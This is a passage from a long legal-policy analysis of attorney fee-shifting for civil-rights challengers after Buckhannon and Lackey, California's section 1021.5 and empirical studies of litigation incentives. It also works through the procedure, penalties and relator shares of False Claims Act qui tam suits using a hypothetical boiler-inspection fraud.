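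A legislature can avoid most of these results by defining who counts as the winner. Congress did so for the Freedom of Information Act, which lets people sue agencies for documents. After *Buckhannon*, an agency could resist a valid request and then release the documents just before judgment without owing fees. Congress amended the Act so that a requester can also recover fees after an enforceable written agreement or, if her claim is not insubstantial, "a voluntary or unilateral change in position by the agency". A narrower option is the Fourth Circuit's test, which the Supreme Court overturned in *Lackey*. It allowed fees when a preliminary injunction gave the plaintiff concrete and irreversible relief and the case ended because she needed nothing more from the court. Under that test, judges would not have to ask why officials changed course, but a challenger whose opponent gave way before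 any ruling would get no fees.

### How much the winner collects

Courts start with the lodestar, which is reasonable hours multiplied by a reasonable rate. In the example, that is 300 × $400 = $120,000. The rate is what local lawyers of similar skill charge, even if the challenger's lawyer works for a charity and charges her nothing.

The Supreme Court explained how to adjust fees for partial success in *Hensley v. Eckerhart* (1983), a suit over conditions in a Missouri state hospital where patients won on five of six issues. If the challenger spent 100 of her 300 hours on a separate claim that she lost, the judge should leave those hours out and award $80,000. If the lost claim rested on the same facts as the winning one, the judge looks at the overall result. She gets the full fee for an excellent result, even if the court rejected some of her arguments, and less for a limited one. The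 Court called the degree of success the most important factor. It also hoped that fee disputes would not become a second major lawsuit.

The lodestar does not compensate lawyers for the cases they lose, and *City of Burlington v. Dague* (1992) bars judges from increasing it for that reason under ordinary federal fee statutes. A landowner had sued over pollution from a city landfill, and the trial judge had raised his lawyers' fee by 25 percent to reflect the risk of losing. Justice Scalia objected that a difficult case already takes more hours or commands a higher rate, so the increase would count the difficulty twice. He also objected that the largest increases would go to the suits least likely to succeed.

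The objection is sound against a multiplier that judges set case by case. It is weaker against a single multiplier fixed in the statute, which would make strong cases profitable without making weak ones attractive. With a multiplier of 1.5, the challenger's lawyer breaks even on average in cases with a two-thirds chance of winning and loses money on weaker ones.

Courts rarely increase a fee for exceptional work either. In *Perdue v. Kenny A.* (2010), lawyers for about 3,000 foster children in Georgia won sweeping reforms, and the trial judge raised a $6 million lodestar to $10.5 million. The Supreme Court sent the award back. It presumed that the lodestar is enough and allowed increases only in rare cases, with specific evidence of circumstances such as an hourly rate that clearly understates the lawyer's market value or an exceptional delay in payment.

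In *Farrar v. Hobby* (1992), the plaintiffs asked for $17 million and won one dollar. The Court held that they had prevailed, because even token damages change the legal relationship between the parties, but that the reasonable fee for such a victory is usually nothing. They lost a fee award of $280,000. This matters less to a challenger who asks only for an injunction or a declaration, since a judge who grants it has given her everything she asked for. But if she adds a large damages claim to keep the case alive and recovers only a token sum, she could lose her fees.

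### Whether the parties can bargain the fee away

*Evans v. Jeff D.* (1986) began as a class action for children with emotional and mental disabilities in Idaho's care. Shortly before trial, the state offered virtually all the reforms the children's lawyer had sought, on condition that he give up any claim to fees. He worked for a legal aid organisation and felt that his duty to his clients left him no choice. He accepted, then asked the court to approve the reforms without the waiver. The Supreme Court upheld the waiver. It reasoned that the right to fees belongs to the client, who may trade it for something she values more, and that defendants would settle less often if they could not know their total cost in advance.

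The Court was right that a ban on fee waivers could prevent some settlements. But a client who waives fees gives up money that would have gone to the lawyer, so almost any offer on the merits is worth taking. In the example, the state can offer full relief, insist on a waiver, and leave the lawyer with 300 unpaid hours. Justice Brennan warned in dissent that fewer lawyers would take such cases.

A drafter who shares that concern could forbid the parties to discuss fees until they have settled everything else, require a judge to approve any waiver, or give the fee to the lawyer instead of the client. In *Flannery v. Prentice* (2001), a case under the state's employment discrimination law, California's Supreme Court held that a fee award belongs to the lawyer unless lawyer and client have agreed otherwise. Even so, a client who controls the settlement can still pressure her lawyer to forgo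 the award.

### California's section 1021.5

In 1977 California added to its Code of Civil Procedure much the same doctrine that the U.S. Supreme Court had rejected in *Alyeska*. Section 1021.5 lets courts award fees to a "successful party" whose case has enforced an important right affecting the public interest, whichever law created the right. The case must have significantly benefited the public or a large group of people, the need for private enforcement and its cost must make an award appropriate, and it must be unfair to take the fee out of any money the challenger won.

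For almost half a century, California's judges have been deciding which rights are important enough to justify a fee award, which suggests that the task is more manageable than the *Alyeska* majority feared.

The test for financial burden resembles the calculation a self-interested plaintiff would make before suing. In *Conservatorship of Whitley* (2010), the California Supreme Court told judges to multiply the money the challenger stood to gain by her chance of winning and compare the result with her legal costs. Someone who could expect $500,000 from a case costing $120,000 would not need a fee award as an incentive to sue. A challenger who seeks only a ruling expects no money, so she easily meets the test.

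California also kept the catalyst theory. *Graham v. DaimlerChrysler Corp.* (2004) arose after the company had overstated the weight that a truck could tow and then, once buyers had sued, offered to take the trucks back. The state's high court declined to follow *Buckhannon*, but it answered the worry about meritless suits with three conditions:

- The suit must have been a substantial reason why the defendant provided the main relief that the plaintiff wanted.
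- The claim must have had enough merit to make the defendant fear losing, as opposed to fearing the expense of a trial.
- The plaintiff must have made a reasonable attempt to settle before suing.

The settlement condition also helps governments, because a state that would have corrected its mistake on request can do so before anyone incurs legal fees.

California judges can also multiply the lodestar to reflect the risk of losing. In *Ketchum v. Moses* (2001), the state's high court refused to follow *Dague*, reasoning that a lawyer who may never be paid is in effect lending her services and that lenders in the market charge for such loans. The multiplier is discretionary, and judges may consider that taxpayers will bear it.

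The table compares the two systems for the 300-hour challenge, assuming that the challenger in California relies on the state constitution. She would normally have to bring that claim in state court because federal courts cannot order state officials to obey state law.

| How the case ends | Federal fee under section 1988 | California fee under section 1021.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Final judgment for the challenger | $120,000 | $120,000, or $240,000 with a multiplier of 2 |
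| Consent decree that leaves fees to the judge | $120,000 | $120,000, or $240,000 with a multiplier of 2 |
| Preliminary injunction, then repeal of the law | $0 | Possibly the same as after judgment |
| Government gives way before any ruling | $0 | Possibly the same as after judgment |
| Settlement in which the challenger waives fees | $0 | $0 |
| Defeat on a reasonable argument | $0 | $0 |

*Civil Rights, Prevailing Party* (2025), a California Attorney's Fees post, suggested that *Lackey* might affect the state's own fee statutes. That seems unlikely to happen soon for section 1021.5, because its wording differs from that of the statute in *Lackey* and the California Supreme Court had already considered and rejected the reasoning on which *Lackey* builds.

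### When the challenger wants only a ruling

The choice of rule matters most to a challenger who seeks no money. If she claimed damages, her case could continue after a repeal or change of policy, and she could pay her lawyer a share of the award. Without such a claim, the fee is her only source of payment, and the government can often prevent her from earning it.

The Supreme Court's answer to strategic mooting is that a claim for damages keeps a case from becoming moot, but a plaintiff usually cannot solve the problem by adding one. Section 1983 does not allow damages against a state. Officials sued personally are generally immune unless they violated clearly established law, and the law is rarely clearly established when the point of the suit is to establish it. Cities are easier to sue for damages because they do not have this immunity. Damages are therefore least available against the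 defendants who can change the law.

A lawyer with a 50 percent chance of winning a case that goes to judgment would recover an average of $60,000 towards a bill of $120,000. If the state would repeal the law in half of the cases she would otherwise win, the average falls to $30,000, assuming she has done the same work by then. California's catalyst theory could bring it back to $60,000, and a multiplier of 2 would then raise it to $120,000, her break-even point.

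Under the federal rule, a challenger with an overwhelming case may be less likely to collect fees than one with a merely good case, because a government is most likely to give way when it expects to lose. Repeal also harms the public because it leaves no final ruling on what the constitution requires, so another legislature can pass a similar law with no precedent against it.

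## What fee-shifting has done to the number and kind of challenges

The best evidence that people sue more when suing pays better comes from a change in damages rather than fees. *Congressional Mobilization of Private Litigants* (Farhang 2007) studies the Civil Rights Act of 1991, which raised the value of claims under Title VII, the federal ban on job discrimination based on race, sex, religion or national origin.

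Before the Civil Rights Act of 1991, workers who won Title VII cases could recover their lawyers' fees, but the only money they could win for themselves was back pay, so a worker whose boss harassed her without cutting her pay could collect nothing. A committee appointed by Congress had concluded that the sums at stake were sometimes too small for workers to find a lawyer, even with the prospect of a fee award. The Act added punitive damages, compensation for suffering and for other financial losses, and the right to a jury. It did not change what counted as discrimination, so Farhang could study the new remedies separately from the right itself.

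He counted the charges that workers must file with the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission before they can sue under Title VII. He could not use lawsuits because the court statistics lumped all job discrimination suits together, and a new disability law brought a wave of them from mid-1992. His data cover 92 quarters from 1980 to 2002. He controlled for unemployment, the size of the workforce, education, press coverage, the ideology of federal appeals judges and several other influences, and estimated that the Act raised charges by 58 percent.

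| Type of charge | Average number per quarter | What the 1991 Act added | Estimated change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sex | 6,169 | Wider damages and juries for the first time | +83% |
| Religion | 485 | Wider damages and juries for the first time | +130% |
| National origin | 1,937 | The same, unless the claim also counted as one about race | +81% |
| Race | 8,469 | Less, because an 1866 statute already offered both | +36% |
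| All Title VII charges | 16,291 | | +58% |

Charges rose least where the Act added the least to existing law. Farhang also ran the same test on age discrimination charges, which fall under a statute the Act did not change, and found no effect. A general rise in workers' willingness to complain would probably have increased those charges too.

The 58 percent may overstate the growth in lawsuits, since the Commission investigates charges at no expense to the worker. Some of the rise in sex discrimination charges may also be due to the Senate's televised hearings on Anita Hill's allegations of sexual harassment against Clarence Thomas, then a Supreme Court nominee. The hearings took place in October 1991, a month before the Act passed. But they can hardly explain the rise in charges about religion.

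### The evidence on fees

Farhang describes only one earlier study of a law that Congress passed to attract more suits. In that study, Eisenberg and Schwab (1988) examined the 1976 Act that brought fee awards to section 1983 suits. They found "scant evidence" that it had increased the number of people suing officials for damages over constitutional violations.

Farhang suggests three reasons why the two laws may have had different effects. Potential plaintiffs may know about damages but not about fee rules. The 1976 Act may have raised the value of a claim by less than the 1991 law did. And by 1991 people may have learned to pay attention to such incentives.

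The second reason seems the most important. If a suit costs $60,000 and has an even chance of success, a plaintiff who cares only about money needs more than $120,000 at stake to sue without fee-shifting, and more than $60,000 with it. The fee provision therefore changes the decision only for people whose claims are worth between $60,000 and $120,000. Someone with $5,000 at stake still expects to lose money, and someone with $500,000 at stake would have sued anyway. Eisenberg and Schwab thought their result contradicted the economic model, but the model predicts little change if few claims fall in the middle range.

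National totals of private suits can't separate the effect of fee-shifting from the effect of new rights to sue. In Burbank and Farhang's *Rights and Retrenchment*, the rate of private suits enforcing federal statutes rises from about 3 per 100,000 people in 1967 to 13 in 1976, 21 in 1986 and 29 in 1996. The rate had therefore more than quadrupled by the year Congress passed the fees Act. But Congress was also adding fee provisions to other statutes and creating new rights to sue over. Carroll (2025) cites Farhang's count of 275 federal fee-shifting provisions favouring plaintiffs enacted between 1887 and 2004.

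### What organisations reported after *Buckhannon*

The Supreme Court rejected the catalyst theory in 2001 despite a warning that plaintiffs with good but expensive claims would stop suing. The majority called the warning "entirely speculative and unsupported by any empirical evidence". Albiston and Nielsen tried to supply that evidence in a 2007 article, *The Procedural Attack on Civil Rights*. In 2004 they surveyed American voluntary organisations that employed at least one lawyer and used litigation or similar proceedings to benefit outsiders. They drew 1,200 names at random from a list of 4,588 and removed those that did not meet these criteria. Of the 270 that remained, 221 (82 percent) responded.

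When organisations were asked whether *Buckhannon* had made it easier or harder to pursue their goals or had made no difference, 35 percent said harder and one organisation said easier. Many of the others had little to lose from the decision. A quarter of the organisations that reported no harm received none of their budget from fee awards, and some mainly handled damages claims or defended tenants and debtors.

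The harm was concentrated among organisations that try to change policy:

- An organisation that spent 80 percent of its legal effort on cases meant to bring about wider change had nearly three times the odds of reporting harm of one that spent 20 percent.
- Working on civil rights, the environment or poverty raised the odds more than tenfold.
- The odds were more than seven times as high for organisations that also reported harm from the Court's decisions on sovereign immunity, which limit damages claims against states.

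Conservative organisations were no less likely than others to report harm.

The sevenfold figure deserves the least weight. Albiston and Nielsen treat reported harm from the immunity decisions as a sign that an organisation sues states, but it is also a second complaint about the same Court, and an organisation that dislikes the Court's decisions in general might make both complaints. The result for policy cases is more convincing, because how an organisation divides its work is closer to a matter of fact.

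The survey has less detail on which cases organisations dropped. One respondent said the decision "makes us less likely to do cases because we can't get attorney's fees". Others said private lawyers had become less willing to take referrals or work with them. Albiston and Nielsen did not count the clients turned away or the fees lost, and make no claim about the size of the effect.

Albiston and Nielsen also did not count how often defendants conceded to avoid paying fees. One organisation that frequently sued federal agencies said the agencies made "strategic decisions to moot out cases" before judgment. Albiston and Nielsen also describe a suit by parents who wanted a public school district to provide suitable teaching for their son, who had Down's syndrome. A judge ordered the district to provide services while the case continued, and later held it in contempt for disobeying. After almost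 three years the two sides agreed on a plan for the boy. The parents asked for $136,172 in fees and received nothing, because no court order contained the plan.

Several respondents reported that *Buckhannon* made settlement harder, although it was supposed to make it easier. Before the decision, a government could agree to change a policy without admitting fault, and a judge would decide the fees later. After it, organisations that depended on fees held out for a court judgment, which took longer.

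The survey responses are recollections from people who wanted the decision reversed, and the survey has no measurements from before 2001 to check them against. Albiston and Nielsen acknowledge the risk of bias but note that harm appeared mostly where they had predicted it. This is some reassurance, though the lawyers who answered could have made the same predictions. Environmental organisations were among those more likely to report harm, even though courts had kept the catalyst theory under several major environmental statutes. They may have been thinking of their other cases, or of a threat that had not yet harmed them.

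Comparing states would be more reliable. California and New Jersey kept the catalyst theory for claims under their own laws, and Albiston and Nielsen suggested studying whether private enforcement developed differently there than in states that dropped it.

### How judges respond to more suits

In *Special Incentives to Sue*, Lemos argues from empirical evidence that fee-shifting and enhanced damages do not reliably produce more suits. When they do, she argues, judges worried about their caseloads and excessive litigation adopt procedural rules that weaken the incentives and interpret the underlying rights more narrowly. The incentives could then leave the public with less protection than it had without them.

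Eisenberg and Schwab's result supports the first argument for fees, but Farhang's findings make it harder to maintain for damages. On the second argument, the Supreme Court's rulings on the catalyst theory, enhancements for risk and fee waivers have weakened the incentives. Concern about extra litigation over fees was one reason for *Buckhannon* and *Lackey*.

The claim that judges narrow the rights themselves is harder to prove. The Supreme Court decided five Title VII cases in May and June 1989 and two more before Congress acted. All seven rulings favoured employers, on matters such as the burden of proof, time limits and fees. They fit the backlash Lemos describes, but the Court's new conservative majority explains them at least as well. Title VII charges had also been falling since the mid-1980s, although charges are not lawsuits and judges may still have felt overworked. To separate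 the two explanations, a researcher would have to compare how the same judges treat rights that carry strong incentives and similar rights that do not.

Burbank and Farhang emphasize politics. They argue that conservatives in the first Reagan administration knew they could not repeal popular rights, so they tried to weaken the means of enforcing them. The effort largely failed in Congress and had only occasional success through amendments to the federal rules of procedure. It succeeded in the Supreme Court, which over four decades turned federal law against private enforcement, especially in civil rights. They think the public hardly noticed because the decisions concerned technical questions. Their *Litigation Reform* reported that, as of 2014, the issue had been declining in Congress since the mid-1990s but was at its highest level ever on the Court.

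*Lackey* only partly fits this account. Justice Kagan, a Democratic appointee, joined the majority, and conservative groups, including the Alliance Defending Freedom and the National Rifle Association, supported the drivers. The *Harvard Law Review*'s comment, *Civil Rights Attorney's Fees Awards Act of 1976*, notes that Justice Jackson appealed to her conservative colleagues by pointing to the harm to religious plaintiffs but did not persuade any of them.

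Burbank and Farhang mainly describe changes in the law, and they acknowledge that the effects are hard to measure. Farhang's study of job discrimination gives some idea of their size. The 1989 decisions had no detectable effect on the total number of charges. But the appeals courts' move to the right through judicial appointments between 1981 and 1991 was associated with a fall of about 29 percent, presumably because workers and their lawyers expected to lose more often. The later 58 percent rise from a single statute more than offset that fall, leaving charges about 12 percent above where they started.

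But Congress has to pass the statute. It responded to *Alyeska* within two years and to most of the 1989 decisions by 1991. After *Buckhannon*, it restored the catalyst theory for requests for government documents, but two Senate bills from 2002 and 2003 to restore it generally died in committee. A legislature that depends on private challengers should expect to amend its fee rules more than once.

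### Early evidence on *Lackey*

The available figures on *Lackey* concern fees that lawyers lost in cases they had already taken. A California judge refused the immigrants' lawyers $3.7 million, and an appeals court threw out a $372,219 fee award against the University of Florida, where professors had challenged a policy that stopped them from testifying against the state. The university said it had given them permission before they sued and changed the policy within weeks of the suit.

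The evidence on whether lawyers now choose different cases consists of statements. In April 2025, two months after the decision, Law360 interviewed lawyers on the challengers' side. Deborah Golden, who represents prisoners, said she had to weigh the risk of losing fees when deciding which cases to accept. Angela Ciolfi, whose organisation represented the drivers in *Lackey*, said it was "almost certainly" true that fewer lawyers would take such cases. Cecillia Wang of the American Civil Liberties Union expected the decision to hurt small firms more than large organisations that raise money from donors. Law360 also reported that experts found it difficult to know how many clients lawyers might turn away.

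Virginia predicted to the Court that a ruling for the drivers would encourage plaintiffs to rush for temporary orders and discourage officials from repealing bad laws. The University of Florida described another case, in which a dispute with a Christian fraternity lasted less than two years and the argument over fees lasted six. That case shows that the old rule could lead to expensive fee disputes, but it doesn't show how often this happened.

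Several of the lawyers' predictions can be checked against court records. They expect more plaintiffs to add a claim for token damages to keep a case from becoming moot, and more to sue individually instead of as a class. If they are right, both changes should appear in section 1983 complaints filed after February 2025, but less strongly in California's state courts because of the catalyst theory. The number of cases affected is also uncertain. The *Harvard Law Review*'s comment states that civil rights suits often end after a preliminary injunction, but its source is a brief that the American Civil Liberties Union and others filed in support of the drivers.

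### Suits that seek a change in official conduct

Farhang studied claims for money, mostly against employers, and Eisenberg and Schwab studied damages suits against officials. Only Albiston and Nielsen looked mainly at organisations that ask courts to change what governments do. Their design is the weakest of the three, but their results can be reconciled with Eisenberg and Schwab's.

An organisation that sues to change a policy does not expect to profit, so a fee award will not lead it to bring a case it would otherwise avoid. The award reimburses the organisation, which can then spend the money on its next case. Suppose donors give it $600,000 a year and each case costs $120,000. Without fee awards, it can bring five cases a year. If it wins half its cases and recovers its full costs in those, its average net cost per case is $60,000 and it can bring ten. If governments then avoid paying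 in half of the cases it would have won, the average net cost rises to $90,000 and the number of cases falls to between six and seven.

The example ignores delays in payment and assumes that donors do not make up the difference. But it shows how a fee rule could matter a great deal to these organisations without noticeably changing national statistics. In 2005 private plaintiffs filed more than 35,000 civil rights suits in the federal courts, excluding those brought by prisoners. If a few dozen suits over state policies were never filed, that total would hardly change, although one of them might have affected more people than a thousand individual claims.

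A legislature that wants to keep experienced organisations in court therefore has reason to pay their fees when officials give way. There is much less evidence that the same payment would encourage people who have never sued to do so, especially if they have something to lose. Farhang's results suggest that such people respond to money they can keep, but he studied suits against employers, and the same sums might not persuade people to challenge a government.

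## Running a qui tam case under the False Claims Act

The False Claims Act offers a challenger money she can keep, and its rules let her estimate the amount before she files. Most of the procedure dates from 1986, when a Senate committee concluded that the government could not reduce fraud on public funds without citizens' help (U.S. Senate, 1986).

Suppose a company has a contract to inspect boilers in federal office buildings. It charges $2,500 per inspection and sends a separate invoice for each one. Its bookkeeper compares the invoices with the inspectors' timesheets and finds 400 invoices for inspections that nobody carried out. The government has lost $1 million.

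Most relators are current or former employees of the defendant, according to *A False Claims Act Timeline* (Helms and Sawyer, 2026), a handbook chapter for lawyers who defend these cases. That majority may be shrinking. Gibson Dunn's *False Claims Act 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) cites a Justice Department estimate that data miners, who search public records for signs of fraud, have filed more than 45 percent of complaints since fiscal year 2024.

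### What counts as a false claim

*Qui Tam* (Doyle, 2021) lists seven kinds of violation, including presenting a false claim for payment, using a false record to support one, and improperly avoiding a debt to the government. The Act doesn't cover tax claims. In general, a relator must prove that the defendant made a false statement or ran a fraudulent scheme, did so knowingly, and thereby caused the government to pay or give up money. The falsehood must also be material, meaning it could influence the decision to pay.

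An invoice for an inspection that never took place easily meets the tests of falsity and materiality, but a broken promise may not. Gibson Dunn describes a 2026 case about Detroit's transport service for disabled passengers, in which the relators alleged that performance reports used a 40-minute pickup window instead of the required 30 minutes. The city had certified that it "agrees to comply" with federal rules. The Sixth Circuit held that this was a promise about the future, so it could not be a false claim.

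A defendant acts knowingly if it knows the truth, deliberately avoids learning it, or recklessly disregards it. An honest mistake is not enough. In *United States ex rel. Schutte v. SuperValu* (2023), the U.S. Supreme Court held that knowledge depends on what the defendant actually believed, so a company cannot escape liability by later offering a reasonable excuse that it did not believe at the time.

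The Fourth Circuit applied that test in 2026 to a drug manufacturer accused of reporting prices in a way that reduced the rebates it owed Medicaid, the public health programme for people on low incomes. The manufacturer had asked the responsible agency to change a rule so that it would not have to add together several discounts on the same drug, and the agency had declined. The court held that one could infer from this that the manufacturer knew its reported prices might well be false, and let the case continue.

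The state-of-mind rule also limits the use of qui tam suits when the meaning of a rule is disputed. If a company honestly misreads an ambiguous rule and has ignored no warnings, it owes nothing under the Act, so a relator who correctly identifies the mistake earns nothing. The bookkeeper has an easier case because she has an email from a manager telling his staff to bill for visits that nobody will make.

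### Filing in secret

Section 3730 of Title 31 of the U.S. Code sets out the procedure. The bookkeeper files her complaint in the government's name, and the court keeps it sealed from the public and the company for at least 60 days. She must also give the government a written disclosure of "substantially all material evidence and information" she has. Once someone files, nobody except the government may bring a related case on the same facts, so she has a reason to file quickly.

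The disclosure lets government lawyers assess the case before anyone pays for a lawsuit. Helms and Sawyer explain that emails and invoices help investigators decide whom to interview and which records to request. If the disclosure has little detail, investigators have to find those leads themselves. A busy prosecutor may also give a badly written complaint less attention.

The seal protects the investigation. A company that does not know about the complaint has no reason to delete records or pressure witnesses, and any criminal inquiry can continue undisturbed. Once investigators send the company a civil investigative demand, which is an order to produce documents, answer written questions or testify, it can guess that it is under investigation, although it may not know who complained or what the exact allegations are.

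Sixty days is rarely enough, so the government typically asks the judge for another three or six months, for which it must show good cause. *Digging Into FCA Stats* (Mayrell, 2021) uses Justice Department data on cases that ended between January 2009 and June 2020. Courts unsealed 28 percent of qui tam cases in the first year and 31 percent in the second. The other 41 percent stayed sealed for more than two years, including 12 percent for more than four. The data have gaps, and because they omit cases still sealed in June 2020, they may understate the longest waits.

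In a case against Corporate Management Inc., the government asked for 18 extensions of the seal over eight years. Holland & Knight's *Opposing Endless Extensions of the 60-Day Seal Period* (2023) recounts the defendants' complaint that officials had reviewed documents and pressed for a settlement without telling them about the claims. Dinsmore's *5th Circuit Trims FCA Award* reports that the appeals court called the overuse of the seal "inexcusable". The court also held that the government had sued too late over much of the conduct, which eliminated more than half of the damages awarded at trial. Such a delay can also reduce the relator's award, because it is a share of what the government recovers.

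In May 2026 the head of the Justice Department's Civil Division tried to shorten the wait in cases about fraud on federally funded, state-run benefits programmes. *Accelerating Review and Enhancing Enforcement in Benefits Fraud Matters* (Shumate, 2026) requires government lawyers to review new complaints within 60 days where practicable, and within 120 days at most. They must then investigate further, seek dismissal or let the relator litigate. Further investigation can take up to another 120 days, and extensions need approval from senior officials.

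Gibson Dunn doubts that the department can meet these deadlines, partly because relators are often slow to send their complaints to its Washington office. Shumate expects faster review to leave relators to litigate more of these cases themselves, particularly when the scheme is simple and the potential damages are below $10 million. The boiler case would fit that description, but it does not involve a benefits programme.

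### Who controls the case

Before the seal period ends, the government must either take over the case (intervene) or decline to. In Mayrell's data, it declined in about three-quarters of cases, excluding those that relators had already dropped.

If the government intervenes, it runs the case and is not bound by anything the bookkeeper has done. It can settle over her objection if a judge holds a hearing and finds the terms fair, adequate and reasonable. She remains a party, but the judge can limit her witnesses or her questioning if her participation would delay the government's case or harass the defendant. The government may also pursue the claim in another way, such as through an administrative penalty proceeding. She keeps the same rights there, so officials cannot avoid paying her by moving the claim out of court.

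If the government declines, the bookkeeper can run the case herself, although defendants in several courts are arguing that this is unconstitutional. The government can still ask for copies of the court papers, ask the judge to pause her evidence-gathering if it would interfere with a related investigation, or join later for good cause. It can also ask the court to dismiss the case. She needs the government's consent to settle or drop the case, according to the Department of Justice's (2011) primer on the Act.

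The consent requirement reduces the risk of bribery that comes with letting a challenger keep only part of the penalty. Once the bookkeeper has filed, the government has her evidence and she cannot drop the case in return for a secret payment. The company could still try to pay her not to file.

### What the company owes

A liable defendant pays a penalty for each false claim on top of triple damages. Sidley Austin's *Department of Justice Announces 2025 Inflationary Adjustments to FCA Penalties* (2025) lists penalties of $14,308 to $28,619 per claim, if assessed after July 3, 2025, for violations after November 2, 2015.

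Those amounts still apply in 2026. The annual adjustment depends on October price data, which the statistics agency could not produce in 2025 because of a government shutdown. Vought (2026), in *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026*, therefore told agencies to keep using the 2025 levels.

At the minimum penalty, the boiler company owes:

- **Damages:** 3 × $1,000,000 = $3,000,000
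- **Penalties:** 400 × $14,308 = $5,723,200
- **Total:** $8,723,200

At the maximum penalty the total is $14,447,600.

The number of invoices greatly affects the total. If the company had billed the same $1 million on four invoices, the minimum penalties would come to only $57,232 and the total to $3,057,232, though the public would have lost just as much. Helms and Sawyer note that several courts have recognised that the constitutional ban on excessive fines could limit awards under the Act. That limit seems most likely to matter in a case with many small invoices.

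Under section 3729 of the U.S. Code, a judge can reduce the multiple from three to two if a company reports its own fraud promptly and cooperates fully. The company must come forward before any legal action has begun and before it knows of an investigation. In the example, the reduction would save it $1 million in damages. The possibility of a secret complaint like the bookkeeper's therefore puts pressure on companies to report fraud before they hear from the government, because they may lose the discount if they wait.

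### Settlement and the relator's share

Many cases never go to trial. In Mayrell's data, more than a quarter of qui tam cases ended under seal or within a month of unsealing, often because the two sides had already reached an agreement. Gibson Dunn reports that the Justice Department has long refrained from seeking penalties in settlements, to encourage defendants to cooperate. The department broke with that practice in April 2026 in a case about a contractor's diversity programmes.

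Suppose the boiler company would settle for $2 million, which is twice the loss. The table compares that settlement with a judgment, assuming the company can pay in full.

| Outcome | Total recovery | Relator's share if the government intervenes (15–25%) | Relator's share if it declines (25–30%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Settlement at twice the loss | $2,000,000 | $300,000–$500,000 | $500,000–$600,000 |
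| Judgment with minimum penalties | $8,723,200 | $1,308,480–$2,180,800 | $2,180,800–$2,616,960 |
| Judgment with maximum penalties | $14,447,600 | $2,167,140–$3,611,900 | $3,611,900–$4,334,280 |

Multiplied damages let the government pay the relator and still recover its loss. If the company had to repay only the original $1 million, giving the relator 25 percent would leave the government $250,000 short. With the $2 million settlement, the government keeps at least $1.4 million.

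The lower range mainly pays a relator for her information. Her share within that range depends on how much she "substantially contributed" to the case, but Helms and Sawyer point out that neither the statute nor the Justice Department's manual lists factors for setting it. The higher range also pays her for conducting the litigation and accepting the risk of losing.

The extra payment for litigating without the government is fairly small. Moving from the midpoint of the lower range to that of the higher one raises the relator's share from 20 to 27.5 percent, or by $150,000 in the settlement. In Mayrell's data, the government obtained a settlement or judgment in 90 percent of the cases it joined, while 90 percent of the cases it declined ended with no recovery. Government lawyers presumably choose the stronger cases, so intervention does not explain the whole gap. Even so, a relator who cares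 about money should put most of her effort into persuading the government to intervene.

Suppose that litigating a case the government has declined to join would cost the whistleblower $600,000, and that the company would have to reimburse all of it if she won. To break even, she would need a 52 percent chance of winning if she received 27.5 percent of the $2 million settlement, or a 20 percent chance if she received the same share of a judgment at minimum penalties. Fewer than 20 percent of the declined cases in Mayrell's data succeeded, although many declined cases end early and cost much less than $600,000.

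### Reduced shares and legal fees

If the government intervenes and the court finds that the case rests primarily on information from certain public sources, such as a government audit or news report, the relator can receive at most 10 percent, or $872,320 of the minimum judgment in the example. Information that the relator herself provided does not count as public-source information for this purpose.

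A judge can also reduce the share of a relator who "planned and initiated" the fraud, and the statute sets no minimum. A relator convicted of a crime for her part in the fraud must leave the case and receives nothing. Even if the bookkeeper entered some of the false invoices on her manager's orders, that alone would not make her a planner. Limiting this reduction to planners seems sensible, because people who carried out a fraud often have the best evidence of it, and a ban on paying any participant would discourage them from coming forward.

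The defendant pays a successful relator's reasonable legal fees and expenses on top of her share of the recovery. The government never pays them. If she loses a case that the government declined to join, she may have to pay the defendant's fees if the case was clearly frivolous or meant to harass.

A relator may have to bear her own legal fees even when the government recovers money. Gibson Dunn describes the case of Conyers, a veteran who drove supply convoys in Iraq and accused a contractor of taking kickbacks and using mortuary trailers to carry supplies, among other things. The government intervened and settled different claims against the contractor for more than $13 million. Conyers received no share of that money because none of it came from his own claims. In 2026 the Fifth Circuit held that he could not recover his legal fees either, because the Act awards fees only to relators who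 receive a share. Two other appeals courts had reached the same conclusion.

### Protecting the insider

The bookkeeper may lose her job long before she receives a share. The seal hides her complaint for a time, but her employer may suspect her, especially if she has already questioned the invoices. The Act therefore gives employees, contractors and agents a separate claim for dismissal, demotion, threats or harassment in retaliation for lawful steps to prepare a qui tam case or other efforts to stop a violation. They have three years to sue.

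A worker who wins can get her job back with the seniority she would have had, and she receives twice her lost pay, plus interest, compensation for other harm and her legal fees. If the company dismisses the bookkeeper from a job paying $70,000 a year, and she is out of work for two years and wins her claim, it owes her $280,000 for lost pay, before interest. She keeps the whole amount, and under the statute it does not depend on whether the fraud case succeeds.

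For an insider, the Act's protection against retaliation can matter more than a few extra percentage points of the recovery. Most qui tam cases bring in nothing, but a worker with a strong retaliation claim can still recover her lost pay. She has to prove that the company dismissed her because of what she did about the fraud, which may be difficult if the company can point to another reason. The provision does not mention job applicants, so it may not help her much if other companies in the industry refuse to hire her.

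## Screening out weak and opportunistic claims

The bookkeeper in the boiler case earns her reward by bringing the government evidence it lacks. The reward also attracts people who copy a published accusation, repeat someone else's complaint, or file a weak case hoping the company will pay to end it. Congress added most of the filters in the False Claims Act in response to such abuses.

### Suits that copy what the government already knows

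In the 1930s, electrical contractors around Pittsburgh rigged the bidding for local projects that the federal Public Works Administration largely paid for. Federal prosecutors charged them with fraud, the contractors did not contest the charges, and a court fined them $54,000. A man named Marcus then sued them under the False Claims Act, which entitled him to half of any judgment. He won $315,000, made up of $203,000 in double damages and $2,000 for each of 56 violations.

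In *United States ex rel. Marcus v. Hess* (1943), the government and the contractors told the U.S. Supreme Court that Marcus had taken his case from the indictment. Marcus denied it and claimed that he had paid for his own investigation and found more evidence than the prosecutors had. The Court held that he could sue either way, because the Act let "any person" sue and made no exception for people who had discovered nothing. When the government warned of "unseemly races" to profit from its investigations, Justice Black replied that it should take that argument to Congress. On the same day, the Court relied on *Marcus* to revive another informer's suit in *United States ex rel. Ostrager v. New Orleans Chapter, Associated General Contractors* (1943).

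Justice Jackson, dissenting in *Marcus*, would have reserved the "rich rewards" for people who had in good faith contributed something to enforcing the law. But even a relator who copies an indictment may contribute something. Marcus risked having to pay the costs of the suit, and the government's half of the judgment, which prosecutors had not sued for themselves, was $157,500, almost three times the criminal fines. Paying a relator who copies an indictment is clearly wasteful only if officials would otherwise have brought the civil suit themselves.

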